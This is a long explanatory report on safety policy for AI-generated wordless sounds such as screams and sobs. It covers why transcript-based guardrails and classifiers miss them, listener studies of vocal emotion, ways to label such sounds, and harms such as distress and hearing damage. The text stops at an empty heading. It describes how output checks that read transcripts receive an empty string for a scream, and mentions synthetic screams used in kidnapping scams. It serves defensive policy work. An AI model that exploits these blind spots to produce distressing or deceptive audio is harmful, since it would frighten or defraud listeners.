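# Safety policies for harmful sound that contains no words

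## Wordless sound, and how safety systems built for text work

Wordless sound is any sound without language, whether it comes from a voice, like a laugh or a scream, or from an object, like breaking glass or a siren. AI systems now produce both speech and wordless sound on request, and some wordless sounds can do harm. Most of the policies and filters that developers use to prevent harm date from when AI output was text, and they work by checking words.

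Suppose a user asks a voice assistant to scream, and it screams for two seconds. According to OpenAI's *Realtime*, a reference for developers who build on the company's voice models, every audio answer comes with a transcript. In this case the transcript is empty because the scream contains no words. A filter that checks transcripts would receive the same empty line for a giggle or a gunshot. In practice, some speech recognition systems write "aah" or a label such as "screaming". This is of limited help, because either could describe a scream for a horror film or one meant to convince a man on the phone that kidnappers have his wife.

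### Sobs, sirens and sobbed sentences

A *nonverbal vocalization* is a sound of the human voice that is not a word, such as a laugh, sob, scream or sigh. Psychologists often call it a "vocal burst" or "affect burst". A *sound event* is a recognisable sound that no voice makes, such as a gunshot, a siren or breaking glass. *Prosody* is the melody, rhythm and loudness with which someone speaks words, so it is not wordless sound. But it can convey the same feelings as a vocal burst, and people easily confuse the two.

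*Introducing the Oxford Vocal (OxVoc) Sounds database* (Parsons, Young and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes prosody, which conveys a speaker's state through the intonation of speech, from vocal bursts such as crying, screams, laughter and sighs, which have no linguistic content. Bursts range over a wider set of vocal features because they don't have to meet the physical requirements of speech. Researchers who study prosody need speech to record, so they usually ask actors to read neutral sentences or strings of invented words. Parsons and colleagues could instead cut their bursts from home videos and online diaries. They collected 173 clips from adults, infants and pets, each a second and a half long, and listeners' ratings of the clips agreed closely.

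If a woman says "please come home" while crying, a transcript records the words but not the crying, which counts as prosody as long as it affects how she says them. If she stops talking and only sobs, the sob is a nonverbal vocalization, and there are no words to transcribe. A recorded siren in the background is a sound event, with no voice for a speech recogniser to process. The sobbed sentence is the easiest of these for a text filter to handle, because part of its meaning survives the conversion to text.

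Some sounds are hard to classify as either words or wordless sound. "Mm-hmm" has a spelling and a settled meaning, though few people would call it a word. An infant's babble has syllables but no meaning.

### What now makes these sounds

Voice assistants used to be chains of separate models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice used one model to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. Information could be lost between models. *Audio language models*, which take sound as input and in some cases also produce it, replaced these chains. In 2025, OpenAI's gpt-realtime generated speech without converting to text in between and, by the company's account, could pick up on a user's laughter, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI’s real-time API picks up laughter, accents, and switches languages*.

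GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time, so it can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking. OpenAI claims that people strongly preferred it to the previous voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. It now powers ChatGPT Voice, and more than 150 million people a week use at least one of ChatGPT's voice features. Developers have been able to build on it since September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) advertises control over an agent's tone, pace and style.

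That control extends to sounds without words, and OpenAI's guide *Prompting GPT-Live* shows developers how to produce them deliberately. One sample prompt sets up a friend who giggles at a slip of the tongue and then laughs helplessly through the rest of the story. Another creates a forest sprite who should add "a gasp or mock sob", with the instruction to "perform the sounds, never read stage directions". A third asks for a haunted radio drama with a frightened human and a creature that ends its lines with a sinister chuckle.

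Text-to-speech models read a script aloud, and the newest ones also take stage directions. ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company, released Eleven v4 in late September 2026. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*, describe tags that users can type into the script, such as [laughs], and claim that the model follows them more accurately than its predecessors did. They also report that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind comparisons. Their other examples of tags include [light rain] and [phone buzzing], so a product sold for speech now also makes non-vocal sounds.

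Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS five days before Eleven v4 came out. In *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*, Rechis and Cowen (2026) call it and its lighter version Google's "most expressive audio models yet". In *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*, Keverenge (2026) presents it as a solution to the difficulty of making a synthetic voice pause, show emotion and occasionally sigh. The model can also copy an authorised voice from a 30-second sample, so it can produce a sigh in a particular person's voice.

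A *text-to-audio model* turns a written description into a sound, not necessarily speech. For example, a user can type "a window breaking two floors down" and get that noise. ElevenLabs includes a sound-effects model in *ElevenCreative*, its suite for media producers. A speech model produces laughs as an addition to words, but a sound-effects model's whole product is wordless sound, so the user's description may be the only text a developer can check.

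Video models can generate soundtracks as well as pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Audio* page advertises Veo as a generator of "cinematic video with audio". These soundtracks may contain very little language. OpenAI withdrew its Sora product in April 2026, but *Sora 2 is here* (2025) provides an example in a sample prompt for a five-second shot of a dragon over a glacier. The prompt calls for wind, the thunder of wings, creaking ice and a brief exhalation spelled "Rrhh—". It includes no speech and rules out music, so an accurate transcript of the clip would contain at most one syllable.

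### Three safeguards that work by reading

A developer who wants to keep a text model safe begins by listing what it should not produce. This list, with a definition for each kind of content, is called a *harm taxonomy*. When OpenAI tested GPT-Live, it concentrated on self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance on AI, violence, and sexual content, which are typical categories. The people who label data, build filters and train the model use the taxonomy to decide what counts as a violation, so any gap in it carries over to every later safeguard.

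A taxonomy covers sound only if someone includes it. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated in October 2026, lists audio, voice samples and music among the inputs and outputs it governs, so it applies to a scream. It is harder to decide which screams violate the policy, because definitions made for text tend to depend on what a passage threatens, encourages, explains or describes. A scream does none of those things in the ordinary sense, even when it frightens the listener more than a written threat would.

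*Classifiers*, models that sort content into categories, then apply the taxonomy. Here the categories are the kinds of harm and "none of these". OpenAI's developer documentation calls such checks guardrails and puts them at two points. An input guardrail blocks a disallowed request before the main model runs, and an output guardrail checks the answer before it leaves the system. In a text chatbot, the request and the answer are both words, so the same kind of classifier can check both.

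How a voice system can be checked depends a good deal on its architecture. The older design converts speech to text, produces a text reply, and then converts that reply to speech, so all the checks can run on text. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide recommends this design where developers want a lasting transcript and want to run policy checks before the system answers, with speech generated only after the workflow has approved a reply. These checks don't cover the sound itself, because the user's speech becomes text before the first check and the reply becomes speech after the last. If the approved script contains a tag for laughter, the classifier has processed only the word "laughs", and whether the laugh sounds warm or cruel is determined later, when the speech is generated.

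An audio language model has no text stage between input and output, so any transcript is a by-product. A separate speech recogniser transcribes the user's half of the conversation, and OpenAI warns developers to treat that transcript as "a rough guide" because it may differ from the voice model's interpretation. Filters still use it. For example, LiteLLM makes a proxy that sits between an application and OpenAI's models, and its *Realtime API Guardrails* documentation describes a check that runs after the recogniser has produced text and before the model replies.

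For the model's side of the conversation, OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes output guardrails that run on the transcript of the reply, by default after every 100 characters and again at the end. Text usually arrives faster than a voice can speak it, so the guardrail can often cut off a bad sentence before the user hears it. The general method, a *transcript check*, turns audio into text, normally by speech recognition, and runs a text classifier on the result. With the two-second scream, the transcript never reaches 100 characters, so only the final check runs, and it receives an empty string.

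The alternative is a *waveform classifier*, a model that labels the sound signal itself instead of a transcript. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the large developers use one on their voice products. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) mentions "active classifiers" that can halt a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), its safety account of the newer model, describes checks on inputs and outputs that can steer a response, interrupt it or end the call. OpenAI doesn't specify in either document whether these systems take in sound or text.

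Classifiers also block content they should allow. Developers measure this with *hard benign examples*, harmless content that resembles harmful content. The haunted radio drama in OpenAI's prompting guide would make a good one, because a filter that blocked every gasp of fear would block it too.

*Refusal training* teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Developers train it on many requests paired with the answers they want, some of which are refusals, until it also declines similar requests that were not in its training data. In a running system, the model refuses after the input classifier has passed the request and before there is any output for the second classifier to check. This is an advantage with wordless sound because refusing doesn't require a transcript of the output. When a user uses words to ask for a scream, the model can refuse before it produces any sound.

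How far this goes is uncertain. A live assistant can laugh along with a story without being asked to, so if it laughs at someone in tears, there was no request it could have refused. The training may also be more closely tied to language than it seems. OpenAI trained GPT-Live to respond safely with the infrastructure it uses for its flagship models, then tested it on two sets of spoken prompts. One set came from recordings of real users, which OpenAI transcribed before it generated and graded the replies. For the other, OpenAI generated text prompts from its safety policies and converted them into speech. OpenAI interprets good results on the second set as a sign that the safety training transfers to clear, deliberately constructed risks, though perhaps not to real use. Written and spoken requests both contain words, so an answer that consists only of a sob is further removed from the text-based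 training than the spoken requests OpenAI tested.

Red teamers, who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, also tested the model with the outer checks switched off, which is the most direct way to see what training achieves alone. OpenAI lists impersonation, self-harm, scams and audio-specific perturbations among the subjects they covered, but does not mention wordless output.

Developers could in principle adapt each safeguard by writing definitions that cover sounds, building classifiers that process the audio signal, and training models on audio to refuse. Some of these safeguards may still work when the output has no words, and others may not. That depends first on what a sob or a scream conveys to a listener, which psychologists have catalogued in some detail.

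## What laughs, cries, screams and sighs convey

To find out what a sound conveys, psychologists usually play people a short recording, without a picture or a story, and ask them to pick an emotion from a list, move a slider or type a word. Listeners agree far more than they would if they were guessing. They still disagree often, and much more about some sounds than others.

Listeners can usually tell broad types of sound apart. Young, Parsons and colleagues (2016), in *Sensing Emotion in Voices*, asked 556 students to sort the Oxford recordings of real laughs and cries into distress, laughter and sounds with no emotion. Accuracy, corrected for lucky guesses, was above 90% for adult voices, above 80% for infants' cries and above 70% for infants' laughs, but only 26% for babble, which the researchers had classed as having no emotion.

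### Twenty-four kinds of vocal burst

Cowen and colleagues (2019) tried to sort vocal bursts much more finely. *Mapping vocal emotion*, the supplement to their paper, describes their method. Of their 2,032 vocal bursts, 426 came from 44 professional actors in India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. Eleven American volunteers supplied the rest. The researchers gave them scenarios, such as a sip of cold water on a hot day or a collision with a rude businessman at a bus stop, and asked for a fitting wordless sound. They also kept spontaneous sounds from the session, such as a volunteer's laugh at how extreme a sad scenario was.

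About a thousand people then judged the sounds online. For each sound, twelve listeners each chose one of 30 categories, another twelve described it using any of 600 terms, and nine rated it on 13 scales, such as how pleasant or aroused it seemed. Cowen and colleagues concluded that listeners can reliably tell apart 24 kinds of emotion in vocal bursts.

Listeners' judgments were reliable but not unanimous. On average, the most popular of the 30 labels received between 43% and 49% of the votes, depending on where the recordings came from.

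Many sounds seem to lie between two emotions, so a single label would misdescribe them. Cowen and colleagues compared each sound's votes with its ratings on the 13 scales. Among sounds that most people called angry, those with more votes for pain also had ratings closer to those of typical pain sounds. This usually held even after the researchers allowed for how much the raters disagreed, which suggests that the votes weren't split only because some people heard pure anger and others pure pain.

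### Six kinds of scream

When an experiment mixes laughs, sobs and screams, listeners can often judge the emotion just by recognising the type of sound. Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules (2021) removed this cue in *The emotional canvas of human screams* by using only screams. They took 30 from films, television, advertisements, YouTube and sound libraries, and classified each by the situation in which it occurred. Eleven came from happy situations, six from painful ones, five each from frightening and surprising ones, two from anger and one from frustration. The 182 student listeners heard every scream six times, each time rating from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with a statement such as "This person is FRIGHTENED."

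The screams conveyed some information about the situations they came from. When the statement matched the original situation, the odds of a higher rating more than doubled. But the listeners agreed with each other only moderately. Engelberg and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 0 means ratings from different people have nothing in common and 1 means they agree completely. The correlation was 0.45 for fear and pain, 0.32 for happiness and 0.24 for frustration.

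Frühholz, Dietziker and colleagues (2021) recorded screams in a laboratory for *Neurocognitive processing efficiency for discriminating human non-alarm rather than alarm scream calls*. Twelve people with no acting experience imagined situations meant to produce pleasure, sadness, joy, pain, anger or fear, and screamed accordingly. The fear instruction described an attack by an armed stranger in a dark alley, and one joy instruction described a favourite team's World Cup victory. Each person also shouted a plain "ah" as a neutral comparison. The researchers kept 420 recordings, cut each to 0.8 seconds and set them all to the same loudness.

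A separate group of 23 listeners rated screams of pain, anger and fear as clearly more alarming than screams of pleasure, sadness and joy, so Frühholz and colleagues called the first three types "alarm screams". Loudness can't explain the difference, because the researchers had equalised it. The gap could be wider outside a laboratory, where a frightened person may scream louder than a happy one.

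### How ratings become dimensions

Researchers often summarise ratings like these as a few "dimensions of meaning", and the data from Engelberg and colleagues provide a small example. Averaging the ratings over listeners gives a table with a row for each of the 30 screams and a column for each of the six emotions. Anger and frustration had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match, so their columns contain almost the same information. Anger and happiness moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.70. Fear had no significant correlation with any other emotion.

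Principal component analysis replaces the six columns with new ones, each a weighted sum of the old. The first new column captures as much of the variation among the screams as possible, and each later column captures as much as possible of what is left. If each original column has a variance of 1, a new column with a variance below 1 captures less variation than a single original column did, so Engelberg and colleagues dropped every such column.

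Two survived. Their variances were 3.99 and 1.15, which are 66.4% and 19.1% of the total of 6. Two numbers per scream thus preserve about 86% of the variation in all six ratings. To interpret the new columns, researchers check how strongly each original rating correlates with them:

| Rating | First dimension | Second dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Anger | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Frustration | 0.89 | 0.16 |
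| Fear | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| Surprise | −0.84 | 0.40 |
| Happiness | −0.87 | 0.02 |

The first dimension separates pain, anger and frustration from happiness and surprise, and the second is almost entirely fear. The researchers chose the names, because the calculation produces only weights.

The number of dimensions a study finds depends heavily on the questions listeners are asked. Six rating scales can't yield more than six dimensions, while Cowen and colleagues offered 30 categories and found 24. They also criticise methods that work from correlations between judgements, like the one used for the screams, because these can't show whether listeners use a single category, such as awe, differently from every other. Finding two dimensions for 30 screams is therefore compatible with finding 24 for 2,032 assorted bursts, and neither number is a count of the feelings a voice can express.

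### What makes a scream alarming

Screams and cries are mainly open vowels, and they vary in pitch and in how regularly the vocal folds vibrate.

Researchers link alarm most often to *roughness*. A voice sounds rough when its loudness rises and falls about 30 to 150 times a second, which listeners hear as a harsh buzz rather than separate pulses. Arnal and colleagues (2015) proposed that roughness defines screams and is absent from ordinary speech. In their experiment, as Engelberg and colleagues summarise it, listeners heard rough screams as more fearful than screams with the rapid changes in loudness filtered out.

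Frühholz and colleagues found that the modulation was concentrated around two rates, roughly 60 and 160 times a second. Listeners found screams more alarming when the modulation at these rates was stronger, especially at the slower rate. Together the two rates accounted for about 40% of the variation in the alarm ratings, which is a lot for one acoustic property. Screams of pleasure and sadness were also rough, but listeners did not rate them as especially alarming.

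Engelberg and colleagues found that roughness did not predict how much fear listeners heard in a scream, although listeners rated rougher screams higher for anger, frustration and pain and lower for happiness. Higher-pitched screams sounded more frightened. The two experiments may have produced different results on fear because Arnal and colleagues removed roughness artificially, while Engelberg and colleagues compared natural screams that also differed in pitch, length and speaker.

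Pitch is also an unreliable guide to the emotion behind a scream. Screams from happy situations had the highest average pitch in the collection, about 2,170 hertz, compared with 1,430 for those from frightening ones. A listener who takes high pitch as a sign of fear will misjudge many happy screams.

Cowen and colleagues also had trouble linking simple measurements to emotions, across a much wider set of sounds. Pitch, noisiness and duration had only small correlations with the 24 dimensions of emotion, and sounds within one category varied greatly on all three measures. The emotional information must be in more complex combinations of features. A classifier that Frühholz and colleagues trained on 88 acoustic features sorted the screams in their study correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance.

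It is also uncertain whether the brain gives alarm screams priority. Frühholz and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 people as they listened to screams, and found less activity in auditory and frontal regions for alarm screams than for other emotional screams. The listeners were judging whether the screamer was male or female, so the result may not hold for someone who hears a scream and fears for a child.

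### Sounds that listeners mix up

In their main listening test, Frühholz and colleagues asked 33 people to sort 84 of the screams under seven labels as fast as they could. Joy was the easiest emotion to recognise. When people chose a wrong label, they chose pain, anger or fear more often than any of the harmless options. A second group of 29 people, who heard a largely different selection of screams, erred in the same direction.

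In many of these errors, listeners confused one kind of alarm scream with another, such as fear with pain. Another 35 listeners, who chose between only two options at a time, were slowest and least accurate when both were alarm screams. This kind of mistake may do little harm in practice, because a terrified person and a hurt person both need help. Frühholz and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the wider bias, which is that it is safer to respond to a false alarm than to ignore a real one.

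Because uncertain listeners lean towards alarm, people who review synthetic screams quickly will probably mark some harmless ones as distress. For the same reason, a person who plays a synthetic scream to deceive someone doesn't need a perfect imitation of terror.

How well listeners tell joy from fear depends heavily on which recordings they hear. In the study by Engelberg and colleagues, listeners had trouble recognising happy screams. The odds of a higher rating were about ten times as great for fear as for happiness, and listeners also rated these screams higher for pain and surprise than for happiness. This partly reflects a general habit, because listeners gave fear the highest ratings across all 30 screams, whatever their origin.

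Frühholz and colleagues chose their 84 screams partly by how well earlier listeners had recognised them. This probably removed the most confusing screams, which would explain why listeners in that experiment found joy so easy to recognise. Engelberg and colleagues selected theirs for sound quality and variety of situation. A user who asks an AI system for a joyful scream could get a clear one or a confusing one, and the estimate from Engelberg and colleagues seems closer to what an unsuspecting listener would experience.

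Pain and pleasure are harder to assess. Frühholz and colleagues included screams of sexual delight in their pleasure category, and found both pleasure and pain screams rough. Engelberg and colleagues considered including sexual contexts but left them out to keep the task short. Pain and happiness ratings across their 30 screams had a correlation of −0.80, so listeners did not generally treat the two as alike. Yet the scream listeners rated happiest came from a painful situation. One recording is little evidence of how often such mistakes happen, but it shows that most listeners can agree on a label and still be wrong about the cause.

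Listeners also need time to recognise an emotion. Schaerlaeken and Grandjean (2018), in *Unfolding and dynamics of affect bursts decoding in humans*, cut recordings of ten actors into pieces that all began at the start of the sound, each 50 milliseconds longer than the last. All the sounds were versions of "aaa", so listeners could not use the vowel as a clue. The 80 participants identified the emotion in 43% of the pieces. When the pieces were very short, participants strongly favoured "neutral". Earlier studies reviewed in the paper had found accuracy of 70% to 81% for complete bursts, across sets of five to ten emotions.

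When the sounds were played at full length, their participants recognised fear, anger and disgust better than joy or sadness. Frühholz and colleagues found the reverse for joy. The difference may come from the sounds, since an actor's joyful "aaa" need not be a scream. How easily listeners recognise an emotion depends on what the alternatives are and how long the sound lasts.

### How far the meanings hold across cultures

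Most listeners in the studies so far were students or online workers, many of them in the United States. *Deep learning reveals what vocal bursts express in different cultures* (2023), a study led by Jeffrey Brooks at Hume AI, a company that works on emotional expression in voices, included 4,031 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. They listened to recordings from a set of 2,756 vocal bursts, imitated each sound they heard and judged what it meant.

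If all the sad sounds in a collection come from one speaker, a model can learn the speaker's voice instead of the sadness. The imitations solved this problem because many people in each country copied the same sounds, so the voice varied while the expression stayed roughly constant. The researchers trained a neural network on the imitations to predict what people in each country would hear, then tested it on the original recordings. It found 24 dimensions of vocal expression with distinct meanings, and 79% of the meanings people attributed to them were the same across the five countries.

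*The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026), a review by two psychologists who argue that people everywhere share certain emotional expressions, gives the same percentage for a different measure. It describes an experiment in which Cordaro and colleagues told people in Western Europe, East Asia and Southeast Asia a brief story, such as one about hitting one's leg on a rock, and asked them to choose the matching sound from four. Participants picked the expected sound 79% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

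There is some evidence that wordless expressions of emotion sound similar across cultures. Scientific American's *Why “Ow!” Needs Absolutely No Translation* describes a study in which speakers of English, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish and Turkish expressed pain, disgust and joy without words. The researchers compared the vowels in 375 recordings with those in interjections from dictionaries of 131 languages. According to AIP Publishing, each emotion had its own consistent pattern of vowels across cultures. Interjections for pain, such as "ow" and "ay", also shared open vowels.

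Critics object that such experiments give listeners too much help. Gendron and colleagues (2014) played Western vocal bursts to Himba people in north-western Namibia, who are relatively isolated from Western culture, and let them describe the sounds freely. They did not generally use the expected emotion words, but they did distinguish pleasant sounds from unpleasant ones and, to some extent, agitated sounds from calm ones. In a second task, they heard a story and chose which of two sounds matched it. They succeeded only when the two sounds differed in pleasantness. Gendron and colleagues concluded that voices convey broad feeling across cultures, while specific emotions depend on concepts that people learn.

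Sauter and colleagues had earlier found that Himba listeners recognised several emotions in Western voices. In a 2015 reply, they reanalysed their data and reported that listeners had chosen correctly even when the two sounds were equally pleasant or unpleasant. The two groups also disagreed about how much explanation participants should get before hearing the sounds. An experiment may end up testing whether people understood the story if they get too little explanation, or teaching them the emotion if they get too much.

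In each of Cordaro and colleagues' trials, the four sounds were either all positive or all negative, so participants couldn't succeed just by telling positive from negative. This answers only part of Gendron's criticism, because the story still gave participants the emotion and they only had to pick the best match. Someone who hears a moan through a wall has no story and no list of options. Free description seems the better model for that case, and it produces the weakest agreement.

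Both sides accept that people in very different cultures can tell a pleasant vocal burst from an unpleasant one. They disagree about finer distinctions, such as fear versus pain, which policies tend to need.

### Acted and spontaneous sounds

Many of these recordings are acted. Young and colleagues prefer real expressions, and cite evidence that acted and authentic vocalizations differ physically and that adult listeners can detect the difference. But listeners don't always detect it well. In one laughter experiment that Young and colleagues describe, men tended to judge women's laughs as genuine whether or not they were, and women tended to judge both kinds as simulated.

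The gap between acted and natural sounds may be smaller for screams. Engelberg and colleagues cite research in which professional actors' screams were sometimes indistinguishable from natural ones. Their own collection includes screams from films, which they classified by the situation in the scene, without assuming that the actor felt anything.

Cowen and colleagues question the distinction between posed and spontaneous sounds, since an imagined scene can provoke a real laugh and people often laugh out of politeness. They instead tested whether their laboratory results held for 48 vocal bursts from YouTube videos. Listeners agreed significantly on five sounds as amusement, more than for any other category. For nine of the 30 categories, including distress, embarrassment and shame, they did not agree significantly on any sound. This could be chance, with only 48 clips spread over 30 categories,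 but it is a reason for caution about the finer labels.

A generated sob has no feeling behind it, so the closest human comparison is an actor's sob. If listeners often accept an actor's scream as real, they may well accept a good synthetic one. Laughs could be harder to fake, though the experiment on men's and women's judgements suggests listeners rely partly on assumptions about the person laughing.

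Collections of real recordings also have gaps. The makers of the Oxford collection found no usable cries from adult men online, and Engelberg and colleagues struggled to find happy screams from men. Researchers therefore know less about how people hear these sounds, and developers who collect training data from similar sources will probably find the same shortage.

### How the setting changes what people accept

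People learn early in life the social norms for when to show a feeling and when to tone it down or hide it. Psychologists call these norms *display rules*. Kamiloğlu (2026) studied them in *Vocal display rules in everyday life* by sending 142 adults three short surveys a day for a week. Participants reported where they were, who was with them and which of ten vocalizations they had recently heard or made. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how appropriate most people would find each sound in that situation, producing 3,821 ratings in total.

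Laughs were rated the most acceptable, followed by sighs, while screams and retches were rated the least acceptable. The type of sound accounted for 16.1% of the variation in the ratings, and location for only 2.7%. The average rating across all sounds was slightly higher at home (6.94) than in public places such as shops or libraries (6.27).

The sounds differed more than is apparent from the averages. Participants found screams more appropriate at parties, bars and friends' houses than in public places, and with close friends or family than with strangers. Screams were also more acceptable in positive, lively situations. Laughter was less acceptable in formal situations and where one person had power over another. Sighs were most acceptable when the person was alone, and moans were more acceptable at home than in public or at work.

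These results don't prove that the setting itself changes how people receive a sound. The screams at parties were probably happier than those in the street, so participants may have been rating different screams. Kamiloğlu suggests playing identical recordings in formal and informal settings to separate the two explanations. Most participants were young women at university, and they reported what they thought others would accept, which may differ from how they would react themselves.

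Even so, the pattern fits the confusions described above. If joyful and frightened screams can sound alike, people must use the surroundings to decide which they are hearing. An AI system often removes those surroundings, for example when it plays a scream through a phone to someone who can't see a party, film or game that would explain it.

Display rules also vary by country. *When to Laugh, When to Cry* (Kamiloğlu, Manokara and colleagues, 2025) compared them in the United States, Türkiye, China and the Netherlands. People generally accepted vocalizations more readily in private and with close companions, but the size of these effects differed between the countries. A developer therefore can't assume that a groan or moan that sounds ordinary to reviewers in one country will sound ordinary in another.

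### Writing labels for sounds like these

Anyone who writes a policy for these sounds will need people to label examples, and the usual practice of giving each example one label discards too much information. If seven of twelve reviewers hear pain in a moan, four hear pleasure and one hears effort, the record should include all three counts. A developer can then set thresholds according to the harm in question. For instance, they might send a sound for further review if three reviewers hear pain, but block it only if nine do.

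It also helps to record the type of sound separately from the emotion. In *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire*, speakers of different languages named each real-life sound both by type, such as a laugh or a moan, and by emotion, such as amusement or pleasure. Reviewers who disagree about whether a scream is happy will usually agree that it is a scream, so a rule can use the type alone where that is sufficient.

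A developer can use the agreement figures from Engelberg and colleagues to estimate roughly how many reviewers it needs. If one listener's ratings have a reliability of *r*, the average over *k* listeners has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take five listeners for fear, nine for happiness and 13 for frustration. The formula also explains how Young and colleagues could report agreement of 0.99 on how positive or negative the Oxford sounds are, because that figure is for an average over 562 people. A developer with a single reviewer per clip should expect a much lower figure.

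A rule should not depend on the difference between two feelings that listeners can't tell apart. Fear and pain could share one category of apparent distress, since people often confuse them and the harms are likely to be similar. Joy and pleasure can't join that category, because a rule against distress would then forbid the sound of a crowd celebrating a goal. For these sounds, the reviewer needs the user's request, the surrounding scene and the intended audience as well as the recording.

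Adding reviewers won't fix a cultural bias if they all come from one place. Reviewers in each market can check the labels used there, preferably by describing some sounds in their own words before seeing a list of categories. If their descriptions agree only on whether a sound is pleasant or unpleasant, the policy has no basis for a finer distinction in that market.

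## Listing the harms a wordless sound can do

A label such as "fearful scream" records what listeners hear, but a developer also has to judge whether the sound could hurt someone. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), a study of AI-generated speech, distinguishes between a *harm* (damage to people), a *hazard* (a possible source of harm) and a *risk* (how likely and how severe the harm is). By these definitions, a scream by itself is a hazard, and whether it causes harm depends on who hears it, what they think it is and what they do next.

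Hutiri and colleagues collected 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 and sorted the harms partly by whether the person harmed was the subject of generated speech, interacted with the system, suffered its effects from outside, or was excluded by it. This helps identify who is affected and who is responsible. Policy writers also need to know how a wordless sound causes harm, because a limit on loudness won't prevent fraud, and a sound can still frighten people under a ban on impersonation.

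A wordless sound can do harm in five main ways. It can distress or injure the person who hears it, make a listener believe something false, depict something a policy restricts, seem to come from a particular person or a child, or affect someone as part of a conversation. One sound can do several of these at once, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Distress and injury

The most direct evidence that sounds can distress people comes from those who review footage of real violence. *Making Secondary Trauma a Primary Issue* (Dubberley, Griffin and Bal, 2015) surveyed 209 people who worked with eyewitness videos for news, human rights and humanitarian organisations, and interviewed 38. Many interviewees said sound was one of the most distressing parts of the work. One photo editor had to watch a video of a prisoner's killing about four times to verify it. The editor turned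 the sound off after the first viewing, but could still sometimes hear the man's screams weeks later. The effect isn't confined to war, as another editor remembered the screaming in videos of a rollercoaster crash at a British amusement park.

In the survey, 40% of respondents reported serious effects on their personal lives, but that figure is for eyewitness footage as a whole. The finding about sound comes from the interviews, and Dubberley and colleagues don't quantify it. The interviewees talked about last words and people pleading for their lives as well as screams, so some of the distress came from language.

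Many reviewers protect themselves by muting videos. Baker, Stover and colleagues (2020), in *Safer Viewing*, sent a questionnaire to about 160 students who investigated human rights abuses from online videos, and 33 replied. Thirty of them limited their exposure to sound when they watched graphic material, and 29 limited their exposure to graphic images. Many said that limiting sound reduced the emotional impact, and one said that sound made it "seem like you're there at the moment of the video." But their courses had taught them techniques like this, so the number who limited sound partly reflects their training.

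Sound is not necessarily more harmful than pictures. For *A behavioral health needs assessment and general psychological well‐being*, Tyagi and Seigfried‐Spellar (2025) surveyed 94 American forensic examiners, who analyse digital evidence for criminal cases. Those who worked on images scored higher than other examiners on 11 of 16 psychological measures, although three of the differences were marginal. Those who worked on audio scored clearly higher on only three measures. Work on images was also associated with higher scores for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but work on audio was not.

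The survey can't isolate the effect of listening in this comparison, because nobody in the sample worked on audio alone. Twenty-seven people did audio work, nearly all of them alongside images, video or both. People also differ in what distresses them most. In *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, police staff described video combined with audio as highly distressing, but for one detective the worst item was a written description of a child's murder. A guide for investigators from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, similarly notes that some people find crying children the hardest thing to hear, while others are most affected by visible injuries.

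Emergency call-takers hear emergencies without seeing them, so their experience comes closer to a test of sound alone. One call-taker in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* described "hearing the mum's scream when she finds her child." *Exploring the psychological health of emergency dispatch centre operatives* summarises a study in which staff reported fear, helplessness or horror in response to 32% of the types of call they received.

 

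In *Systematic review and meta-analysis on the mental health*, Osório, Talwar and colleagues (2024) pooled surveys of call-handlers and dispatchers and compared the results with earlier estimates for ambulance and police staff. In *Prevalence of Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries Among Canadian Public Safety Communicators*, Geoffrion, Boulé and colleagues (2026) surveyed 508 Canadians in similar jobs.

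| Group | Share with probable PTSD | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Call-handlers and dispatchers, several countries | 17.8% (range of uncertainty 12.4–24.0%) | Osório and colleagues |
| Police | 14.2% (10.3–18.7%) | Osório and colleagues |
| Ambulance staff | 11.0% (7.0–14.0%) | Osório and colleagues |
| Canadian communicators, 2020–21 | 29.4% | Geoffrion and colleagues |
| Canadian communicators, earlier survey | 18.3% | Geoffrion and colleagues |
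| Canadian public safety staff generally | 23.2% | Geoffrion and colleagues |

People who only hear emergencies thus seem to fare no better than people who attend them. It is less clear whether they fare worse, because the ranges in the international figures overlap, and the two samples of Canadian communicators differ by 11 percentage points, which is more than the gap between communicators and other staff. Call-takers also hear many words and contend with heavy workloads, staff shortages and little control over what happens next, so none of these figures can be attributed to screams alone.

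All this evidence concerns real events. A generated scream has no victim, and a listener who knows that may find it easier to bear. But nearly all the people Dubberley and colleagues interviewed said that unexpected material affected them more than material they had prepared for, and a synthetic scream can be as unexpected as a real one. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares people who probe AI systems for dangerous behaviour with content moderators, because both groups repeatedly examine and document disturbing material. People who label generated screams have the added difficulty that they can't mute them, but they can lower the volume, read a warning first and take breaks.

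Physical injury depends mostly on loudness and duration. The World Health Organization's standard for personal audio devices allows an adult 80 decibels for 40 hours a week, and every 3 decibels above that halves the safe time. At 110 decibels the weekly allowance is a little over two minutes, so a ten-second scream would use about 7% of it. A single short scream at an ordinary volume is unlikely to damage anyone's hearing. Very intense peaks need a separate limit because a weekly average doesn't adequately reflect them.

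A sound's loudness depends on the signal strength, which the developer sets, and on the listener's device and volume setting. The most likely accident is a sudden jump in loudness, for example when a user turns up the volume to hear a whispered story and the narrator then screams. A developer can limit that jump without interpreting the scream.

### False beliefs

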